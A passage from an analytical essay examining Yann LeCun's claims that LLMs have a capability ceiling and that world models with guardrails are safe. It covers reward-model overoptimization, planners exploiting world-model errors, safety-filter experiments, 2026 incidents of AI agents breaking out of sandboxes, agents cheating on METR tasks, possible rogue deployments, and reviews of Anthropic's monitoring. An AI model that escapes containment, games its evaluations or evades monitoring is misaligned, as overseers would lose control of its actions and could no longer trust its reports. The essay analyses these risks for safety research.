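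The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. To describe this, Gao and his co-authors measured how far optimization had moved the LLM's answers from its original ones, using a standard statistical measure called KL divergence. If *d* is its square root, the true gain when the system generates many answers and keeps the best one is

gain = d(α − βd)

and the gain from reinforcement learning is

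gain = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data, and differ between the two methods. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would cut the gain to about 0.66.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A larger LLM did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one, which is evidence against the idea that more capable systems always do more damage to their targets. Gao and colleagues also showed that random errors that follow a bell curve cannot explain the fall in true quality by themselves. If quality also follows a bell curve and is independent of the errors, part of every increase in the score is real, so true quality should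 keep rising, only more slowly than the score suggests. Because true quality fell, the reward model must have made other kinds of errors, such as systematic ones far from its training data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train an LLM on human preferences directly, with no separate reward model, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

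Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on data. If *M* is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the amount of optimization, measured by KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

Once *K* passes about log *M*, further optimization brings no more gain and may do harm. The formula closely fitted the experiments, which used reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. It also implies that adding data helps only slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion, if the formula holds that far.

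These results concern answers written by LLMs, but they bear on LeCun's design because its planner would minimize a cost that is partly learned. A cost network trained on human ratings has the weakness he sees in fine-tuning, and the planner would search for the cases where that weakness matters.

### Planners that fool their own world models

A planner can also exploit errors in its world model, and researchers have measured this on small versions of the system LeCun wants. One is LeWorldModel, which he developed with academic colleagues. It has 15 million parameters and learns from video and records of actions. To plan, it converts a picture of the goal into an abstract description, then searches for actions that should lead to a state with a similar description. The cost of a plan is

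(distance between the predicted final state and the goal)²

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost function that contains no guardrail. Its main tests measure how often the system reaches its goal in four simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into place. Others measure how well researchers can recover physical quantities from the system's descriptions, and whether its prediction error jumps when an object teleports. These are reasonable tests of a world model, but they don't test the part of LeCun's proposal that is meant to keep people safe. A version of V-JEPA 2, a larger video model from Meta, plans in the same general way.

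LeCun also co-wrote a paper documenting how planning can go wrong. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) examines a planner that repeatedly adjusts its actions in whichever direction improves the predicted result. In a maze test, the predicted result improved steadily but the real one did not. A slower planner, which samples many plans and keeps the best, had almost no gap between predicted and real results. Training the world model on small distortions chosen to confuse it as much as possible largely fixed the faster planner, which then matched or outperformed the slower one in a tenth of the time.

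The slow planner had the problem too. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran it on publicly released world models, including LeWorldModel, in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* In each round, the planner tries 300 sequences of actions and bases the next round on the best 30. After every round, the researchers carried out the planner's current plan in a simulator to see what would really happen.

In one task, a simulated agent had to get through a door in a wall. Its plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of planning, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the world model gave them better and better scores. The planner was finding good plans and then replacing them with bad ones that scored better. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

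Tian and colleagues then looked for a measure that would distinguish bad plans from good ones. On a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 in the wall task, and no measure they tried in that task or a cube-moving task scored above 0.63. Checking whether the prediction looked normal didn't help much, because the world model predicted realistic-looking futures for plans that failed. These results are discouraging for a guardrail that relies on the same predictions.

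The researchers found a partial repair, a small extra network that infers from the predicted states what movement would have produced them. If this differs from the planned movement, the plan gets a penalty. The check raised success in the wall task from 39% to 76% after 30 rounds, though it fell back to 65% after 60. The researchers also traced the original fault to the training data, where the stored positions moved half as far as the pictures showed. The world model had passed its normal accuracy test despite this fault. Correcting the data raised success to 82% without the check.

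LeCun could fairly cite this as an example of how he expects progress to happen, with engineers finding a fault and fixing it. The planner also did much better when it searched for fewer rounds and could look again and make a second plan, succeeding 88% of the time. But the researchers found the fault because they could run thousands of failed plans in a simulator, where failures harmed no one. A second plan can help an agent that has gone to the wrong side of a wall, but it can't undo the harm if a robot knocks over a child.

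### Guardrails on trial

A few researchers have tested guardrails on these world models by counting accidents. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) used LeWorldModel to park simulated vehicles, including a tractor with a trailer. They counted an attempt as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or jackknifed.

One version added a large penalty to any plan that seemed likely to bring the vehicle too close to an obstacle. Another used a shield, which works like a hard constraint. The shield predicted the vehicle's path and widened it by a safety margin based on the prediction errors for 1,000 earlier trajectories. It then checked every position inside the margin and accepted a movement only if the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards.

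| Parking task | Unsafe attempts with the penalty | Unsafe attempts with the shield | Successful attempts with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 36.5% | 0% | 84.4% |
| Tractor and trailer | 41.7% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Car, in realistic scenery | 12.5% | 0% | 99.0% |

This is the best evidence here for LeCun's approach. The two versions differed in more than the shield, but the second version also had accidents when its shield was turned off, in 34.4% of attempts with the trailer. The shielded vehicles had no accidents in 288 attempts, so their true accident rate is probably below about 1%. They also parked successfully more often, so the added safety did not make them less useful.

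*JEPA-Shield* includes a proof that a plan will satisfy the constraints with at least 95% probability at the moments the system checks. One failure in 20 would be far too many for a machine that makes thousands of plans a day, although a stricter margin could lower the failure rate. The proof assumes that obstacles stay still, that the system has judged their positions cautiously, and that it starts with a safe way to stop. It also assumes that the plan the system chooses resembles the trajectories used to set the margin. The guarantee does not cover all the planner's candidates simultaneously, so this last assumption fails if the search systematically picks plans with unusual errors.

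*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports experiments on what happens when a guardrail lacks information it needs. In one task, a real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a learned safety filter was meant to lift the pan before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary camera, which cannot detect temperature, the filter failed in 85% of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it never failed. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice. The camera could show a spill once it happened but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the system had estimated the chance of a spill at below 20%. Both failures from the hallway example occurred in these experiments, as the filter with only an ordinary camera could not recognize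 the harm and the system in the rice task could not predict it.

Training with the extra sensors made the robot safer even when it later had only the camera, though also more cautious. But the researchers knew that temperature mattered. LeCun's world model would leave out unpredictable details, and a detail that seems irrelevant during training may later prove hazardous. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can end up with the same abstract description, so any filter that uses it must treat them alike. In its comparison, a separate network trained only on safety labels did best, refusing the fewest safe actions.

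Unfamiliar situations are harder still. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that, once a scene became unlike its training data, predicted that the robot would teleport from danger to safety. A guardrail that relied on this prediction would not intervene. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares each prediction with what happens next and becomes more cautious when the predictions are wrong. This should help when small errors come before a large one.

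*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. The experiments described here involve parked cars, coloured blocks and cooking, and in each the designers could say exactly what counted as harm. The experiments don't test whether a guardrail would hold against a system that understood it and had a reason to get around it.

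### What the construction secures

LeCun's design has advantages over an LLM. Its rules are explicit, so engineers can read them, argue about them and test them one at a time. Engineers also have decades of experience with this kind of control, and Maes and colleagues cite a 1978 paper on its use in industrial processes. A controller in a chemical plant can keep a tank below a set temperature because engineers know the equations, a sensor measures the temperature, and the controller can do little except open and close valves.

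Even Byrnes sees an advantage in the structure of a design like LeCun's, because researchers know which part holds the world model and which holds the critic. This allows interventions that would be hard on a single undivided network. If researchers learned to read the critic well enough, they might be able to check the system's motives directly.

Another of his readers, Roman Leventov, suggested changes that might make the design possible to align. A separate monitor would track how much of each plan's appeal came from concern for people and how much from gaining power or resources, and would make the system plan again if the balance looked unusual. The world model would change slowly enough for people to keep up with it, and other networks would translate its descriptions into plain language. These are sensible directions for research, but the monitor would be a learned network that could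 fail in unfamiliar situations, and Leventov did not claim that it would guarantee safety.

"Guaranteed Safe AI", a 2024 proposal whose co-authors include Bengio and Russell, lists three requirements for a guarantee: a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that can prove the system meets the specification according to the model. The parking shield is a small example of all three. Its specification is short because collisions and jackknifing can be defined geometrically. Nobody has written a comparable specification for harm to people in general, or a model of the world accurate enough to prove much about a system that runs a company or does scientific research.

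LeCun's structure therefore guarantees only that the planner, while it is in charge, will reject every plan it predicts would break its rules. This falls short of safety because the structure doesn't make the predictions accurate or the rules complete. It also doesn't stop a capable system from altering the module that enforces the rules, unless the system predicts the alteration and a rule forbids it.

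Designers could protect the guardrails by keeping the planner close to familiar situations. *When World Models Lie* describes a filter called UNISafe that treats any state unlike the training data as unsafe. This may be an excellent rule for a warehouse robot. Byrnes considered a similar penalty for a general system and saw a promising idea in it, but he expected the obvious versions to cripple the system's ability to learn new things and do research. A successor that stopped whenever it met an unfamiliar situation would have the limitation that LeCun wants it to overcome.

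## What follows if the ceiling claim is wrong

LeCun's guardrails can protect people from the first general AI only if its makers use his design. Investors have instead put hundreds of billions of dollars into language models. LeCun says LLMs are uncontrollable and treats them as harmless mainly because they are limited, so if they do become general, by his own account nobody will be able to control them. Someone who thought LLMs were easy to control could still expect things to go well if the ceiling claim were wrong, but LeCun could not. In the earlier illustrative calculation, being wrong about the ceiling was enough to raise the sceptic's total risk about fivefold.

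Hawkins has a similar problem, because the AI that arrived would also be a different machine from the one he describes, which has a map of the world but no motives. This is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because limits on what a system can access apply regardless of how it works internally.

LeCun could respond, as he has before, that a general system built from LLMs would no longer be an LLM. That might save the ceiling claim, but the system would still lack the world model and the guardrails he bases his confidence on.

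### The list of 2024 and the results of 2026

LeCun listed what LLMs cannot do in his Harvard slides of March 2024, more plainly than most critics have, so we can compare his list with what happened.

| Weakness on the 2024 slides | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture |
| Reasoning and planning | Agents could finish software tasks that take a skilled person more than two days |
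| Using tools | Claude worked with a proof-checking program on the Riemann hypothesis |
| Factual and consistent answers | Still too unreliable for many uses, according to Marcus |
| Behaving properly | Agents still sometimes did things their makers did not want |
| Learning to drive in 20 hours, or to clear a dinner table at the first attempt | No machine could do either, according to LeCun |

One of the slides demonstrates Meta's image generator with a request for a photo of a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis on a blackboard, helped by an intelligent robot. Less than three years later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous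 problem*, Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its library of known mathematics certified the proof the next day, after running it through several independent checkers.

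LeCun was one of many who underestimated what AI could do in mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, might come in 2050. OpenAI had solved another of the seven in September, but Understanding AI reports that forecasters with strong track records still gave only a 10% chance that any more would be solved by the end of the year.

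The proof was one of a series of results. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. The same month it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is intractable to do even slightly better than the standard approximations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

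Progress in software has been less spectacular but may matter more. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the agent completes about half the time. According to a summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) put the horizon for software tasks at more than two days, about the most the test could measure. The summary adds that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, so the figure may be somewhat too high. Even allowing for that, an agent that completes two days' worth of programming has to plan and use tools.

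These results refute the entries on mathematics, planning and tools, at least for the systems that companies now build around LLMs. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that an LLM can plan only for situations like those in its training data. That is now hard to maintain, since Claude had no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate. Under his formula for compounding errors, Claude would have needed an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of a correct proof. With Lean to catch its mistakes, Claude could make many more and correct them.

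### What a proof leaves open

Gary Marcus made the strongest case for caution two days after the announcement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that general AI has arrived. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone. Claude also had Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics that people spent years writing. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable, and answers in those fields are much harder to check. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which relied on brute force and led to little else.

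The point about checking is a good one. If a computer can mark a model's answers, the model can learn by trial and error from millions of problems, and it can search for longer because failed attempts can be ruled out. If progress has depended on automatic marking, it may be much slower where that isn't possible. The length of the proof also fits Marcus's description of brute force. Alpöge's work with Claude ran to over 250,000 pages, while Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, has a 900-page draft proof that others are still checking.

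His other points are weaker. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and Mint quotes him as saying that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Someone who steers a project without fully understanding it still contributes, but does less of the intellectual work than Marcus suggests. Marcus also writes that he has heard of no new techniques in the Riemann proof, but Moshkovitz found one in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude writes software. It now leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to a list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

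After Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun responded to the proof by pointing out on X that there is still no level-5 self-driving car, meaning one that can drive anywhere in any conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

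The driving lesson, the child who can do housework and the house cat that plans its movements were all in LeCun's 2024 slides, so he did not invent them to explain away the proof. This part of his prediction was specific and has held up. Some users replied that a teenager learning to drive has had 17 years of training, but LeCun would agree, because his theory is that those years gave the teenager a world model. Others pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and may drive better than people do. Those cars narrow the gap, but they are not yet level 5, which requires driving everywhere.

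LLM-based systems may still be unable to learn from cameras and other sensors the way people learn from their senses, or to pick up a physical skill from a few examples. GPT-6's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that they can learn quickly in unfamiliar games, but turn-based games are far more predictable than physical settings such as a kitchen.

If these gaps remain, systems built on LLMs will not match people in every area, and the ceiling claim will be true. But they could still be capable of most of the things that worry people about loss of control. A system does not need to be able to clear a table to break into a computer network, manipulate people in writing or carry out AI research. Mathematics and software are among the skills it would need most, and LLMs have overcome earlier limits in both.

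Better mathematics and programming could also bring the successor closer. Understanding AI observes that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work of improving AI models, though nobody knows whether the proof will lead to faster progress. If LLMs help discover the algorithm they lack, the ceiling claim will have been correct, but the companies running those LLMs will probably get the first chance to use the discovery, and they might not choose LeCun's design.

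### From "never" to "a slow way"

LeCun has conceded some of this, although reports of his remarks can exaggerate the change. On The Information Bottleneck podcast in December 2025, he said that the plan to reach superintelligence by training LLMs further was "never going to work". At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 17 June 2026, he said that building better language models could be one path, but "it's kind of a slow way", according to the Observer. He also described LLMs as highly capable in areas such as coding.

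He had not abandoned the ceiling claim, although his June remark sounds like a retreat to a claim about timing, since a slow way still gets there. The Observer quotes him directly on the slowness but not on where the path leads. In the same conversation, he said that getting beyond the limitations of current systems requires new paradigms. Three weeks later, at the RAISE Summit in Paris, he argued that LLMs are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The June remark may have been a polite way of saying that LLMs will go on improving.

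LeCun made the clearest concession in Seoul on 12 October. According to a Korean news report (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*), he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. In 2024 he had listed mathematics among the things LLMs were bad at, and credited them only with helping people write code.

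This is a reasonable response to the evidence, and he made it five weeks before the Riemann proof. But he did not explain, at least in the published remarks, why a method that can only reproduce existing knowledge in other fields can go beyond it in these two. Marcus's explanation is that a computer can check the answers. If that is the reason, LLM-based systems should keep failing to discover anything new where automatic checking is impossible. If they started making original discoveries in history or business strategy, for example, the sceptics would need another explanation.

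Even the weaker claim that LLMs are a slow path to advanced AI may not be reassuring. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that, by METR's account, the company seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. METR's staff disagreed about some of this, and Anthropic's redactions prevented them from publishing more detailed estimates. Progress on well-specified tasks may also be a poor guide to progress in robotics. Still, a path that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take five at the new one.

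### Leaky sandboxes and fine-tuning

In 2026, AI agents from leading companies broke into outside computer systems that their makers had not meant them to touch. LeCun told Fortune he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. He said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called the incidents totally preventable and said many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

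Others have read the incidents similarly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for one of them. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents involving Claude were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, though it later walked the letter back, as thezvi reports.

LeCun is probably right that a better sandbox would have stopped the agents, but the sandbox's weakness doesn't explain why they tried to get out. If they were doing what people had asked, they were doing it in a way those people would have forbidden if they had thought of it. Russell's climate machine, which lowers carbon dioxide by getting rid of people, also does what it was asked to do. An obedient system with incomplete instructions is a standard example of the alignment problem, so this kind of obedience is no reason to have zero concerns.

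The incidents fit better with LeCun's older opinion that LLMs are not controllable. If he is right about that, one would expect agents that do well on a task by breaking into someone else's computers.

LeCun's proposed remedy, a sandbox, also depends on the ceiling claim. A sandbox is a valuable precaution because it can work without anyone knowing the goals of the system inside. But it has to be secure enough that the system can't escape, and finding flaws in software is a software skill. LeCun exempted software from his criticism of current AI eleven days after the Fortune interview appeared. As models get better at this, sandboxes will have to become more secure, and by his own account the people building them don't understand security well.

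In Seoul, LeCun gave a second defence of present systems, saying that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 slides, in which he wrote that LLMs "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and that fixing the problem would require a major redesign. His case for objective-driven AI depends heavily on his claim that LLMs have this flaw.

He may have meant that fine-tuning prevents most dangerous answers but can never be guaranteed to prevent them all. This reading best fits his earlier statements, including what he told Fridman about strange prompts. That claim would justify releasing a chatbot whose occasional lapses do little damage, but not a system for which one lapse could be catastrophic.

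He may also have been thinking only of answers. A person who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot still has to act on it, and might be unable or unwilling to, whereas an agent acts on its own. If this is what he meant, the remark is consistent with his view that LLM-based agents might be dangerous, but it gives no reason to worry less about them.

Or he may think that imperfect control is enough for a weak machine. According to Park, he told the same audience that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and repeated that progress will be gradual. He was arguing against calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development. He said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

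Each of these readings makes his statements consistent, and under each, the failures that remain after fine-tuning are tolerable only because today's systems can't do much harm. He may also have become more optimistic about controlling LLMs. His position would then depend less on the ceiling claim, but he would have to say what changed his mind, and it would weaken his argument that people need a new design to be safe.

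### Safe because limited

Anthropic is trying to make its language models as capable as possible, but like critics of LLMs, it relies on the models' limited ability for reassurance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. The company's previous report rated the same risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The first claim in the argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing.

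In October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

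The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have redacted it or vetoed its publication, but made no redactions. A deeper investigation might have found the safeguards better or worse than they seemed.

The reviewers' conclusion resembles LeCun's claim in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to take control. But LeCun expects the limits of LLMs to last, while Jurkovic and colleagues were judging particular models at a particular time, so their reassurance will no longer apply when the models improve. If the estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is right, the company has about half as long as it would once have had to find a better argument for safety than the weakness of its models.

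The limits already appear harder to establish. According to URIBurner, METR found earlier in the year that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developers' permission. METR later got much more access to Anthropic's internal data for a second review, about the risks of AI that automates AI research. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

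According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's confidence on that subject had fallen by August because its best tests had become too easy. A test can show that a model is limited only while the model fails it. Once models pass every test, their developers may still believe that some limit is protecting people, but they no longer have test results to support that belief. Anthropic acknowledges that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

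If the claim about limited capabilities is wrong, the company has other claims to rely on. It thinks it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and it has safeguards in case it is wrong. In a heading, the report describes catastrophic harm in that case as "somewhat likely to be mitigated".
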